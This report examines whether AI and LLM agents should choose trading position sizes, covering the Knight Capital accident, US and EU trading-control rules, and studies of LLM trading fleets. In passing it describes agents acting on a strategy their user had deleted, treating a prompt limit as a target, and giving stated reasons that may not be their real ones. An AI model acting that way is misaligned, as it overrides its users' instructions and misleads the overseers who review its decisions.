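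According to Sury, individual trading desks at D. E. Shaw, another large quantitative firm, build their own AI tools, while a central team requires them to log their prompts and enforces rules on which models they may use. These controls could help the firm reconstruct a bad decision, but they do not limit how large a position a desk can take on a model's advice. The firm's ordinary risk limits would cover that.

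An architect at Two Sigma described something similar at the October conference. The firm automatically registers each agent built with its approved tools, along with the agent's owner, its purpose and the systems it can reach. Speaking for himself, he argued that controls should depend on what an agent does, so an agent that summarises support tickets should get less scrutiny than one that releases software. A trading firm could apply the same principle by first deciding which agents can send orders at all, then setting a threshold on position size only for those agents.

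Balyasny's head of quantitative research, Giuseppe Paleologo, has used OpenAI's models to study crowding, where many funds hold similar positions and lose money when they all sell at once (Davies, 2026, *The wittiest quant describes how AI is changing his job*). The results could affect position sizes indirectly, since a fund that finds a position crowded may decide to hold less of it. But using a model to help measure crowding is very different from letting it cut the position.

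Alex Voitenok, deputy chief investment officer at the investment manager Acadian, discussed AI-driven execution under human oversight with Lyudvig (2026) in *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading*. Letting AI execute trades carries less risk than letting it decide their size. An execution program that has to buy 200 contracts can buy them too slowly or at a bad price, but it can't buy 2,000 if its limits work.

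Of these firms, Redding Ridge, which belongs to the investment firm Apollo, comes closest to letting AI set initial positions, though in a slower business. It assembles portfolios of 200 to 400 loans. Preparing a proposed portfolio used to take two or three days of work with legal documents and spreadsheets. According to one of its executives, whose talk Robinson also reports, AI now gets the portfolio 80% to 90% complete in minutes, and portfolio managers refine the rest. Because people work on every portfolio, whatever its size, this example offers little help with deciding which changes could safely skip review.

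By 2025, nearly 30% of the strategies in China's quantitative fund industry, which managed about 1.4 trillion yuan, incorporated AI, according to Caixin Global (2025). This could mean anything from using a news-sentiment score to letting a program set the whole portfolio, so the figure doesn't show how many of these funds let AI choose position sizes.

### Agents that rebalance without asking

Companies that sell AI trading products to individual investors have less reason for secrecy than trading firms and more reason to publicize what their products do. The Miami Herald describes agents that an investor can tell to watch a sector, compare prices with their historical range and rebalance a portfolio when conditions change, without approving each trade. Rebalancing means resizing positions, so this is automated position sizing. Unless the product adds its own limit, an investor who turns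 on such an agent has in effect set the threshold for human review so high that no trade reaches it.

The same article contains the nearest thing to a public claim that hedge funds use threshold review. It cites a company called Digiqt, which says funds are connecting language-model agents directly to trading and risk systems and keeping a person involved in the highest-stakes decisions. The tasks listed are combining research and monitoring compliance, so the agents may not be choosing position sizes. The claim is also weak evidence that large funds work this way, because it comes from Digiqt and not from a fund describing its own practice.

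Claims that AI already runs hedge fund portfolios also need checking against what the funds do. Claw Times cites Turion, a Point72 fund that gained roughly 30% in 2025 up to November, as evidence that AI is moving into portfolio management. Turion invests in companies that make AI chips and hardware. Its gains are evidence that those stocks did well, but they don't show whether a person or a program decided how many shares to buy.

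### How much to hand over

Practitioners disagree about how much AI should decide. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) reports one of the more enthusiastic views, that agents can analyse investments, risks and portfolio choices at a scale human managers cannot. Agents could compare thousands of versions of a portfolio, while a manager may have time to compare only a few. In this view, the agents still assist the managers. Bridgewater's chief executive made the stronger claim that AI finds profits people miss. If he is right, a manager who overrides the model's unfamiliar trades may be removing the trades that make the model useful.

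Griffin has been more sceptical. In October 2025 he said that AI could make a firm more efficient but was unlikely to produce returns that beat the market. He called AI "garbage" in January 2026, according to 赵, and had become noticeably more positive by October, though mostly about its potential for new businesses. He still said that an edge over other investors depends on the creativity and analysis of Citadel's staff. On that view, a firm that lets a model set position sizes is handing over the work that produces its returns.

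Traders interviewed in November 2026 for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected to keep their jobs for a while because agents might go rogue and because human relationships matter in trading. They have an obvious interest in saying so. Their second reason also applies more to execution than to sizing. A trader selling a large block of bonds may have to phone dealers who trust her, but deciding that the fund should hold $20 million of a stock instead of $40 million doesn't require relationships. The risk of a rogue agent applies to both execution and sizing, and it grows with the position size the agent can choose.

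Sury objects to the evidence that firms would use to justify handing over the decision. Firms usually test a trading strategy on past data, and a language model may have read about what happened next. One group of his students built a strategy that predicted Nvidia's rise in 2023 almost perfectly, then failed as soon as they tested it on dates after the model's training data ended. He cites the paper *Profit Mirage*, which found that the best-performing agents lost at least half their performance in the same kind of test.

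An error like this directly affects position size. If half of a model's excess return in testing comes from remembered history, a fund that uses the Kelly rule will hold twice as much as it should. A reviewer who checks the proposal against the same tests won't see the error. To find it, the fund has to look at results from after the model's training data ended, which may cover only a few months for a new model.

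## Knight Capital and the limits that regulators require

Trading firms rarely publish their position limits, so the best evidence of how such limits fail comes from investigations of accidents. On 1 August 2012, the order-routing software of Knight Capital, a US broker, bought and sold billions of dollars of shares by mistake. No AI was involved, and people had written all the code, some of it many years earlier. A working hard limit could have stopped most of the damage.

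The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order setting out the findings of the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### Forty-five minutes of unintended orders

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, partly for customers and partly for itself. Its router, SMARS, took each parent order and sent child orders to exchanges until it had filled the whole amount. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight changed the router's code that summer so that its customers could use the programme.

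The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The order marker that had once activated Power Peg would now activate the new code, provided that Knight had deleted Power Peg.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was full. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. If anything activated the function after that, it would send child orders without end.

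Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when the router processed some orders for pre-market trading. By the market open at 9:30, an internal system had sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them as they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

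After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trading also affected other investors, since in 37 of the stocks Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

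### A $2 million limit that blocked nothing

The unwanted shares collected in an internal account called the 33 Account, which had a position limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected the limit to the router, so exceeding it had no effect on trading. Long and short positions together came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. If they had grown evenly, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

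Knight relied on people to enforce the limit. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. It didn't display the limits, so whoever watched the screen had to know them. The 33 Account also held positions from several sources, which made it hard to see where the new ones came from. Knight knew how to connect a limit to trading, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded limits on profit and loss.

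Senior staff saw large positions building up in the account at the open, but the trading went on for most of an hour. Knight was adding an average of almost $150 million of new positions a minute, so even a quick discussion about what to do was expensive. A person who supervises a fast system needs the authority to stop it before looking for the cause.

Several of Knight's other controls were in the wrong place. It checked customer orders before they reached the router, but those orders were sound. A cap on prices didn't apply to orders that arrived before the open, as these 212 did. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would probably have let them through. The SEC pointed to a simpler check that Knight lacked: comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

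A review threshold on target positions would also have missed the error. Knight's $6.65 billion of stock came from a fault in execution, after the sizing was done, and no person or program at the firm had decided to hold it. A fund that lets AI choose its positions faces this risk as well as the risk of a bad choice, so its hard limits have to count its actual holdings and any outstanding orders. Where Knight's trading groups had position limits, those limits did not count outstanding orders.

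Knight's staff ignored the emails, and trading began on schedule. Requiring prior approval prevents this, because the trade doesn't happen if the reviewer ignores the request.

Knight had an earlier, smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its desks generated quotes from test data left over from a weekend disaster drill and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, the firm didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

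### The US Market Access Rule

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (SEC, 2013). The SEC had adopted the rule less than two years before the accident, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010).

Rule 15c3-5 requires two kinds of financial control. The first is a preset credit or capital threshold for each customer and for the broker as a whole, with finer limits by sector or security where appropriate. The broker must reject any order that would exceed the threshold. The second is an error check that rejects orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that appear to be duplicates. It must apply both to individual orders and to orders over short periods. Knight broke both requirements because its thresholds could not block an order and it had no adequate error check at the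 point where child orders left the router.

The rule applies to brokers and dealers because they have direct access to exchanges. A hedge fund usually has to send its orders through one of them. The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so the fund can't raise the broker's limit when its model computes a larger position. A proprietary trading firm that is a registered broker-dealer has to follow the rule directly.

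For a fund, the rule provides an outer limit, which the broker sets to make sure the fund can pay for its trades. If the broker of the hypothetical $1 billion fund allows it $300 million of exposure, the fund's $25 million purchase of a biotechnology stock, four times the size it should have been, would be far below the limit. If the fund uses three brokers, each one sets a limit for the orders it handles and may not know the fund's total position.

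The rule also makes the broker's chief executive accountable for the controls. The broker must review them each year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for this certification.

In March 2012, five months before the accident, Knight's chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls did comply. The wording was a drafting mistake, and eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake. The more serious flaw was in the review behind the certificate, in which Knight's staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A fund could make the same mistake with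 a review threshold by confirming every year that large changes reach a reviewer, without asking which dangerous changes are never sent to one.

### What European rules require

The EU's rules go into more detail. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which practitioners call RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. The UK kept it after leaving the EU, and the British text of July 2026 contains the same main order checks that ESMA listed for EU firms in February.

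Firms must cap the value and volume of each order, use price collars, and limit how many messages they send to an exchange. A separate control switches the system off after a strategy has repeated a trade a set number of times, and the system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. With a sensible limit, this control would probably have stopped Power Peg early.

RTS 6 also requires each firm to have a kill switch that cancels its own orders. Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, so a firm in Knight's situation would still own the shares. The firm must monitor its algorithms in real time while they trade, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of an event.

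RTS 6 allows a firm to send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated individual must authorise it. Of these provisions, this procedure is the closest to a human review threshold, because a trade blocked for its size or price can go ahead only after a person has approved it.

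Unlike a review threshold, the release procedure is only for exceptional cases. The invented fund sends 20 changes to a reviewer on an ordinary day, and 20 releases a day would hardly count as exceptional, so the fund couldn't set its hard limits low and treat the release procedure as routine review. It would need a separate, lower threshold, which RTS 6 doesn't require. ESMA's soft block could serve as one, and ESMA recommends that overriding it should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details.

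The release procedure is one of several points at which RTS 6 requires a person to act:

| When | What people must do |
|---|---|
| Before an algorithm first trades, or after a substantial update | Someone designated by senior management authorises it |
| While it trades | The trader in charge and an independent risk function monitor it |
| After a set number of repeated trades | A designated staff member switches it back on |
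| After a control blocks an order the firm still wants to send | The risk function verifies the order and a designated individual authorises it |
| Every year | The risk function validates the algorithms, and senior management approves its report |

Hedge funds often fall outside these duties too, for much the same reason as in the US. If a fund isn't an authorised investment firm and trades through a firm that gives it direct electronic access to the market, the firm providing access is solely responsible for compliance. It has to run the fund's orders through its own checks, even if the fund already has its own.

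### No rule on who chooses the size

Neither the US rule nor RTS 6 specifies who or what may decide how large a position should be, or the size above which a person must approve it. Suppose an LLM agent raises a holding from $20 million to $60 million by buying $4 million of stock on each of ten days. Each order is an ordinary size, so none exceeds the caps on orders. RTS 6 requires the firm to set a position limit for the agent's strategy before it goes live, but the firm chooses the figure. If it chose $100 million, nobody would have to review the increase to $60 million before the agent made it.

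The position limit also depends on what the firm counts as one strategy. In discussing testing, ESMA warns that some firms may treat many instruments and venues as a single strategy while others claim to have thousands. A firm with a thousand strategies, each inside its own limit, could still hold far too much of one stock unless it also has firm-wide limits, which RTS 6 calls for where appropriate.

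The testing rules in RTS 6 cover only algorithms that lead to order execution, so they exempt sizing software that makes investment decisions if people carry out its orders without automation. For example, an AI could set a fund's target holding of a bond at $60 million, and a trader could phone dealers to buy it. The rules on testing and on a designated approver would not apply to the AI, even if the trader had no say in the amount.

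The purpose of the rules helps explain these gaps. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule to protect brokers, other market participants and the stability of the financial system. A fund that buys too much of a stock in an orderly way, and can pay for it, mainly harms its own investors. Position size becomes a concern for the whole market when many funds make the same mistake, which a limit set for one firm can't detect.

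### Who answers for an AI's decision

A firm is responsible if its AI chooses a bad position. Under RTS 6, it must be able to trace every order to an algorithm and to a trader, a desk or a client. It must also record who made each material change to its software and who approved it. A firm that buys its software from a supplier remains fully responsible, and ESMA expects it to be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. However, most firms in the 2026 UK survey didn't claim to understand their suppliers' AI systems in depth.

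For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA examined ten proprietary trading firms' own assessments of their compliance with RTS 6, requested data and met with the firms. All ten had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market. At many firms, the checks ran on an internal server that no order could bypass, the kind of control that Knight's router lacked.

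Responsibility was less clear, and at some firms nobody had properly defined or written down who owned the controls. Some lists of algorithms didn't name the people approved to operate them. Compliance staff at some firms knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. Some firms that used outside algorithms poorly understood how their suppliers had developed them. The FCA asked two firms for attestations (formal confirmations) to make sure they made progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

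The review covers only ten firms and doesn't discuss AI specifically, but it suggests that firms find it easier to build a limit than to settle who is in charge of it. A threshold for human review needs both a limit and clear responsibility for it, because somebody has to choose the number and somebody else should be able to object when a trader wants to raise it.

Some of the ten firms went beyond the rules and required every change to an algorithm, however small, to be approved by a senior manager whom the FCA can hold personally accountable. This approval covers changes to the software, not the positions it takes. In the invented Nvidia trade described by Ren and colleagues, the agent bought more shares because of a belief it had stored two days earlier. Nobody had changed its code, so the purchase would not have needed a senior manager's approval.

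### Model validation, and what replaced SR 11-7

Banks have another layer of accountability, called model validation, in which people check whether a model works as intended and where it is likely to fail. For 15 years, US banks followed a supervisory letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced it on 17 April 2026.

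The new guidance recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get a model changed. It also recommends closer scrutiny of models with more influence on the bank's business, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio a model affects. This resembles a review threshold, except that people review the model instead of its individual trades. A bank could combine the two by requiring more demanding validation before a model can control larger positions.

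The guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and doesn't apply to hedge funds.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, including LLM agents that choose positions themselves, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". This leaves out some of the systems whose reasoning is hardest to check. Other AI models remain covered, such as a machine-learning model that forecasts volatility at a bank. It is less clear whether reinforcement learning is covered, because researchers routinely call reinforcement-learning programs "agents" and the footnote doesn't define "agentic".

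Bankers disagree about what this means for them. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complains that banks have to work out the risks of agentic AI on their own. Another in the same publication, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, stresses that banks still have a duty to manage those risks. The footnote supports the second reading, since it tells banks to use their existing risk management to decide on controls for tools the guidance leaves out, but it offers no help with what those controls should be. When the regulators published the guidance, they planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC, one of the three agencies.

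### Whether AI trading needs its own rules

The trading rules, unlike the bank guidance, don't distinguish AI from other software. ESMA notes that neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, specifically addresses AI. The EU's AI Act sets strict obligations that high-risk systems must meet before they can go on the market. It doesn't currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, but the list of high-risk uses comes up for review every year.

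The Knight case is a good argument for keeping the rules technology-neutral. A limit connected to the router would have blocked the orders whatever had caused them, and it would do the same for an LLM agent's orders. Neutral rules also spare regulators from defining AI, and they give firms no reason to relabel a system to avoid a stricter regime. Firms can apply them to new methods without waiting for a new law. ESMA reports that some firms use advanced AI to produce signals that ordinary trading software then acts on, often with no human intervention. It tells firms to consider the full range of signals that such a system might produce when they set their limits.

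Neutral rules are easiest to criticise where they assume that software stays the same until somebody changes it. RTS 6 requires new tests and a new authorisation after a substantial update. A model that recalibrates every night may never have a single update that counts as substantial, yet after six months it could be choosing very different positions. ESMA tells firms to manage the risk that small changes add up to a material change that is never tested, but its briefing isn't binding and doesn't specify how much drift is too much.

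ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. A supervisor can learn much less from an explanation of an LLM agent's decisions than from an explanation of a volatility formula, because the agent's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

Hard limits can therefore stay neutral, but the rules on testing and approving changes need some adjustment for systems that learn or remember. A firm could make that adjustment itself by keeping the last version it tested, running it each day on the same data as the current one, and ordering a new test when their position sizes differ by more than a set amount. For an LLM agent, the older version would need a copy of the agent's memory from the day of the test, and the firm would have to run both versions several times because an agent's answers vary.

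## Six months of LLM agents trading with real controls over size

No trading firm has published a record of AI choosing its position sizes, but a company that runs LLM agents for individual customers has. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) analysed two groups of agents, or fleets, that their company, DXRG, built. The record covers about 90 days of trading between late February and mid-August 2026, with a gap of nearly twelve weeks between the fleets.

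### Two fleets and what their users controlled

The first fleet, DX Terminal Pro, traded for 21 days. Customers funded 3,505 agents with ether, a cryptocurrency, and the agents traded 12 memecoins, tokens that people buy mostly for the joke or the hype. Every trade cost 2.3% in fees. All the agents ran on one model, Qwen3-235B, which had to choose about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or do nothing. The agents made roughly 300,000 transactions worth about $20 million, and 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit.

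The second fleet, DXAP, opened in June, and the paper covers its first 69 days. Customers created more than 500 agents, of which 91 to 117 were active at a time. The agents traded about 100 perpetual futures on the exchange Hyperliquid. These contracts track an asset's price, never expire and let traders take large positions with little money. The agents completed 231,638 decision rounds and 14,596 fills (executed orders). Most accounts held $10,000 of pretend money and traded at live prices. Six users risked real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000. The sizing results come from this fleet, so they mostly concern pretend money.

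In both fleets, users wrote a strategy in plain language and set five sliders from 1 to 5: how often to trade, how much risk to take, how large to make each trade, how long to hold and how widely to diversify. The model chose what to trade, when and how much. Users of the first fleet could pause an agent or sell off its holdings, but they couldn't pick individual trades.

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the first fleet, explains that the sliders only changed the text of the prompt. A separate cap on trade size was a hard limit. The trade-size slider still worked well, with agents spending about 2% of their available ether per purchase at the lowest setting and about 95% at the highest.

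### Five times leverage in calm and wild markets

On DXAP, each position's leverage was its value divided by its margin, the money the agent set aside to cover losses on it. Leverage rose by 0.425 with each step up the risk slider, or about 1.7 from the lowest setting to the highest. When users specified a leverage in their written strategy, the agents followed it closely.

The agents did not adjust leverage to volatility. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how volatile the asset had been in the 24 hours before the agent bought or shorted it. Median leverage was five in every group, although volatility in the most volatile group was 5.7 times that in the least volatile. In the table, one-hour risk is the volatility multiplied by the median position.

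| Group | Volatility per hour | Median leverage | Median position | One-hour risk | Liquidation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5 | $3,500 | $11 | 0.7% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5 | $4,000 | $20 | 2.2% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5 | $5,000 | $35 | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5 | $5,140 | $48 | 3.9% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5 | $5,405 | $66 | 3.6% |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5 | $5,000 | $88 | 4.3% |

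Suppose an agent sets aside $1,000 and opens a $5,000 long position. A 20% fall in the price would wipe out the margin. If hourly price changes are independent, the standard deviation of a day's change is about 1.5% in the calmest group and about 8.6% in the most volatile. A 20% fall is therefore a move of 13 standard deviations in the calmest group, but only 2.3 in the most volatile. To carry the same risk as the calm position, a position in the most volatile group would need leverage of 0.88, which means no borrowing. Volatility scaling, which divides a risk budget by volatility, would have reduced the leverage automatically.

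The agents also tended to take larger positions in more volatile assets, so the typical position in the most volatile group carried about eight times the dollar risk of one in the least volatile. A threshold on notional value would have been a poor guide to which positions needed review. A $5,200 threshold would have flagged the typical position in the fifth group but missed the riskier one in the sixth. A threshold of $50 on one-hour risk would have flagged both.

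DXRG tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt to require agents to work out how far the price could move before the position failed. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the rounds in which they opened a position, but chose the same sizes anyway. Their positions failed more often when they stated it (5.8%) than when they didn't (1.2%). DXRG suspects that agents did the calculation mainly when they were already trading aggressively.

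### Where the liquidations fell

Liquidation means the exchange forcibly closes a losing position when too little of its margin is left. Of the 6,400 positions, 205 ended in liquidation, and these accounted for 74% of gross losses. Of the liquidated positions, 128 (62%) came from agents that combined a momentum strategy, which bets that recent price moves will continue, with the highest setting on the trading-frequency slider. Only about 11% of all positions came from agents with that combination, but roughly 18% of those positions were liquidated, compared with 1.4% of the rest.

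Momentum agents on lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. The paper concludes that users chose the risk when they set up their agents. But these figures can't distinguish the effect of the frequency setting from differences between the users who chose it. A user who set trading frequency to the maximum may also have asked for high leverage in writing.

The researchers also tested whether software could pick out dangerous orders for review. A small language model read each order together with the information the agent had seen. When it flagged a tenth of the orders, it caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, while a simpler model using 25 ordinary measurements caught 57. A person who reviewed every order the language model flagged would have seen eight harmless orders for each one that ended in liquidation, and would have missed about two-thirds of the liquidations because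 they were not flagged.

Flagging every momentum agent on the top frequency setting would have caught 128 with only slightly more reviews. But the authors identified that group after seeing the outcomes, so the rule might do worse on new trades. The language model had an advantage only after reading the order, which suggests that a reviewer needs to see the proposed trade as well as a market summary. The authors call this result provisional.

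### How the display changed what agents bought

DXAP's prompt listed nine "movers": the three contracts with the largest gains, the three with the largest losses and the three with the most trading. Agents opened 46.5% of their positions in contracts on this list, about five times the share that random choice would produce.

To rule out the possibility that agents simply preferred big movers, the researchers compared the third-largest gainer, which was on the list, with the fourth, which was not. The two were similar in market terms, but agents chose the third 290 times and the fourth 160 times. After adjusting for the trend across ranks, the researchers estimated that being on the list made a contract 1.75 times as likely to be chosen. This is the study's best evidence of cause and effect, so whoever decides how many rows an agent sees also influences what it holds.

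The wording and order of prompts also affected agents in the first fleet. In tests before the launch, DXRG moved a sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, and the share of the model's reasoning that mentioned the fee rose from 3% to 74%. When another version told agents to "allocate up to 33%" to a token, some treated the maximum as a target and kept trading to get back to it. A firm that writes a position limit into a prompt could therefore end up with larger positions than if it had left the limit out.

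Because the agents read the same market data, their trades also bunched. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within an hour. They couldn't communicate, but each purchase raised the trading volume and price trend that the next agents saw. In another episode, agents made 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between them. The shared model and prompt probably made the bunching worse, though the researchers didn't isolate either effect. Still, 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute windows when some agents were buying the token and others were selling it.

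### Simple exits did better, but nothing made money

Within 24 hours, 43.2% of DXAP positions had been up by at least 3%, but about half of those closed at a loss. The researchers compared the agents' exits with a fixed rule that sells after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. On the same positions, the rule improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.21 to 0.57. About 60% of the improvement came from closing positions before they reached liquidation.

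The true gain would probably be smaller. In DXAP's simulated accounts, every order filled at the current price, but a real sale in a falling market often fills at a lower one. The rule also works only if the exit orders are in place, and during one 48-hour period a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without them. Knight Capital's $2 million limit was ineffective for a similar reason, because the software never connected it to the trades.

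None of the 16 exit rules the researchers tried made a profit, because the agents couldn't predict which way prices would go. At a common fee rate, the fleet lost $217,000 by late July, and it would have lost $148,000 without fees. Over four days in August, 41% of its completed trades made money, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary Hyperliquid traders. An agent's past results did not predict its later ones.

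Better models didn't help in the one comparison the researchers made. In June 2026 they replayed 416 recorded situations with Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7. Each model's choices fell short of the best available outcome by an average of 2.63% to 2.64%. When the researchers repeated a situation and required a trade, Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases and the Qwen models in 90% to 95%. The full test cost $203.61 with Fable 5 and $8.25 with the cheaper Qwen3.7 model.

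### Did the software matter more than the model?

Barton and colleagues conclude from these results that the software around the model (the sliders, the displayed data and the code that handles orders) determined behaviour more than the model's reasoning did. The evidence for this is good for what agents bought and how they should exit, but weaker for position size.

The replay can't show that models are interchangeable. When the models had to trade, their choices were no better than chance, so the results can't rank them. The replay also compared the contract and direction each model chose, so two models that differed only in bet size could have tied. The live fleets allow little comparison between models, because one model ran the whole first fleet and another ran 86 of the 91 agents active on DXAP in late July.

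Position sizes do differ in experiments with a greater variety of models. In October 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures with the same prompt and software, and let them choose quantity and leverage. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports clear differences in how much risk the models took. According to AI World, Qwen took the largest positions, and GPT-5 and Gemini took smaller ones. In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought about $67,000 of bitcoin exposure with an account worth $10,259. It held the position for almost 16 hours and made a profit, but a 15% fall in bitcoin would have cost it about the whole account.

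Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six models on large US stocks in three historical periods. None of the 91 runs showed statistically significant stock-picking skill, which supports the finding of no edge. With the same prompt in 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash was on average twice as exposed to the market as GPT-5.6 Luna. Wang also gave three models accounts that allowed borrowing, and none borrowed. DXAP's constant leverage of five may therefore come from its prompts and users, not from a general tendency of language models.

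Wang's agents also reacted to danger, but their timing was poor. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at its low in March and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the recovery. An agent that cuts its positions in a crash can still lose money if it sells late and buys back after prices have risen.

Prompts can't guarantee a maximum position size, but they can change sizes a great deal, so the claim that written instructions matter less than software also needs qualifying. DXAP's agents followed the leverage users named in writing, and they often traded far more than the frequency slider allowed when the written strategy called for it. In Wang's tests, telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain or risky cut its share in stocks in all six comparisons, by an average of 30 percentage points.

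*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the authors' view some support. It found that agent design affected results more than the choice of model in two months of simulated trading at live prices. But the agents could only buy, sell or hold, so they made no sizing decisions. The choice of model also sometimes made a large difference. With one agent design, GPT-4.1 earned 41% on Tesla and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned 11%.

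The authors have an interest in their conclusion. T.J. Barton founded DXRG, which builds the kind of software that the paper recommends improving. The company promotes its products enthusiastically, and its press release for the first fleet quoted him calling it "financial Darwinism" (DXRG, 2026). It has published only summary data for DXAP, so outsiders can't fully check the results. But the paper reports that both fleets did badly and retracts three of the authors' earlier findings, which a company writing only to sell its product would have left out.

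The sizing results also come from less than seven weeks on one exchange, with users who chose their own settings. In April, Barton and colleagues reported that users who gave concrete instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as users who just asked the agent to outperform. The instructions may have helped, or the users who wrote them may have been more careful to begin with.

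### What carries over to a professional firm

The amounts these agents lost can't be used to estimate what a trading firm would lose. A firm's risk staff would soon notice that leverage never changed with volatility, and many firms would calculate position size with a formula outside the language model. Few would trade memecoins on public data alone. A firm with its own data and a tested signal may have an edge that these agents lacked. DXAP's accounts also traded separately, while a fund's positions can offset one another or add to the same risk.

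The risk of constant leverage does carry over, because a firm can create it with an ordinary setting. If a manager allows an agent a leverage of five and volatility then triples, the risk of every new position triples even though the setting hasn't changed. No single trade looks unusual, so a threshold on notional value or leverage wouldn't trigger a review. By choosing the setting, the manager made the sizing decision for hundreds of later trades, so changing it deserves at least as much review as a large trade.

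Any firm whose agents keep notes also risks having them act on outdated instructions. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and it was still citing the strategy three weeks later. A risk manager who withdraws permission for large positions could face the same problem if the old permission remains in the agent's memory. The firm would have to clear the memory or, more reliably, lower the hard limit in the code that sends the orders.

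## Which AI trading systems require human approval, and what approval adds

DXRG's customers chose the settings and left each trade to the model. Brokers now let customers connect a language model to an ordinary brokerage account. Most of their products don't require a person to approve every order, and some that do don't limit how much one approved order can lose.

### Three of 26 systems

*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines LLM agents that trade options, contracts whose value depends on the price of another asset. Wang and Saxena searched brokers' documentation, academic papers and GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. They found 215 options agents among 765 GitHub projects. All but 17 dated from 2026, and 60% appeared in the two weeks around one programming contest.

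They then scored 26 systems in depth: all eight broker products they found, both academic systems that qualified, all seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars (a rough measure of popularity), and nine less popular projects picked for variety. They scored each system on 18 safeguards and recorded how freely it can act and the worst loss its orders can cause. A safeguard counted in full only if something outside the model enforced it. They also assumed the most permissive set-up the documentation or code allows, which for a broker's product means an account with the broadest trading permissions.

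| What the system does | Systems | Of these, can reach unbounded loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only gives advice | 4 | 0 |
| Lets the model veto trades that ordinary code proposes | 2 | 0 |
| Places orders, and a person must approve each one | 3 | 3 |
| Can place orders with no mandatory human step | 17 | 10 |

Of the 17 systems in the last row, ten have no approval step and seven require approval only in some cases. All three systems that always require approval can incur unbounded losses. Three systems are too few to conclude that approval is associated with greater danger, but they show that requiring approval doesn't guarantee a cap on losses.

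### Why selling a call can lose any amount

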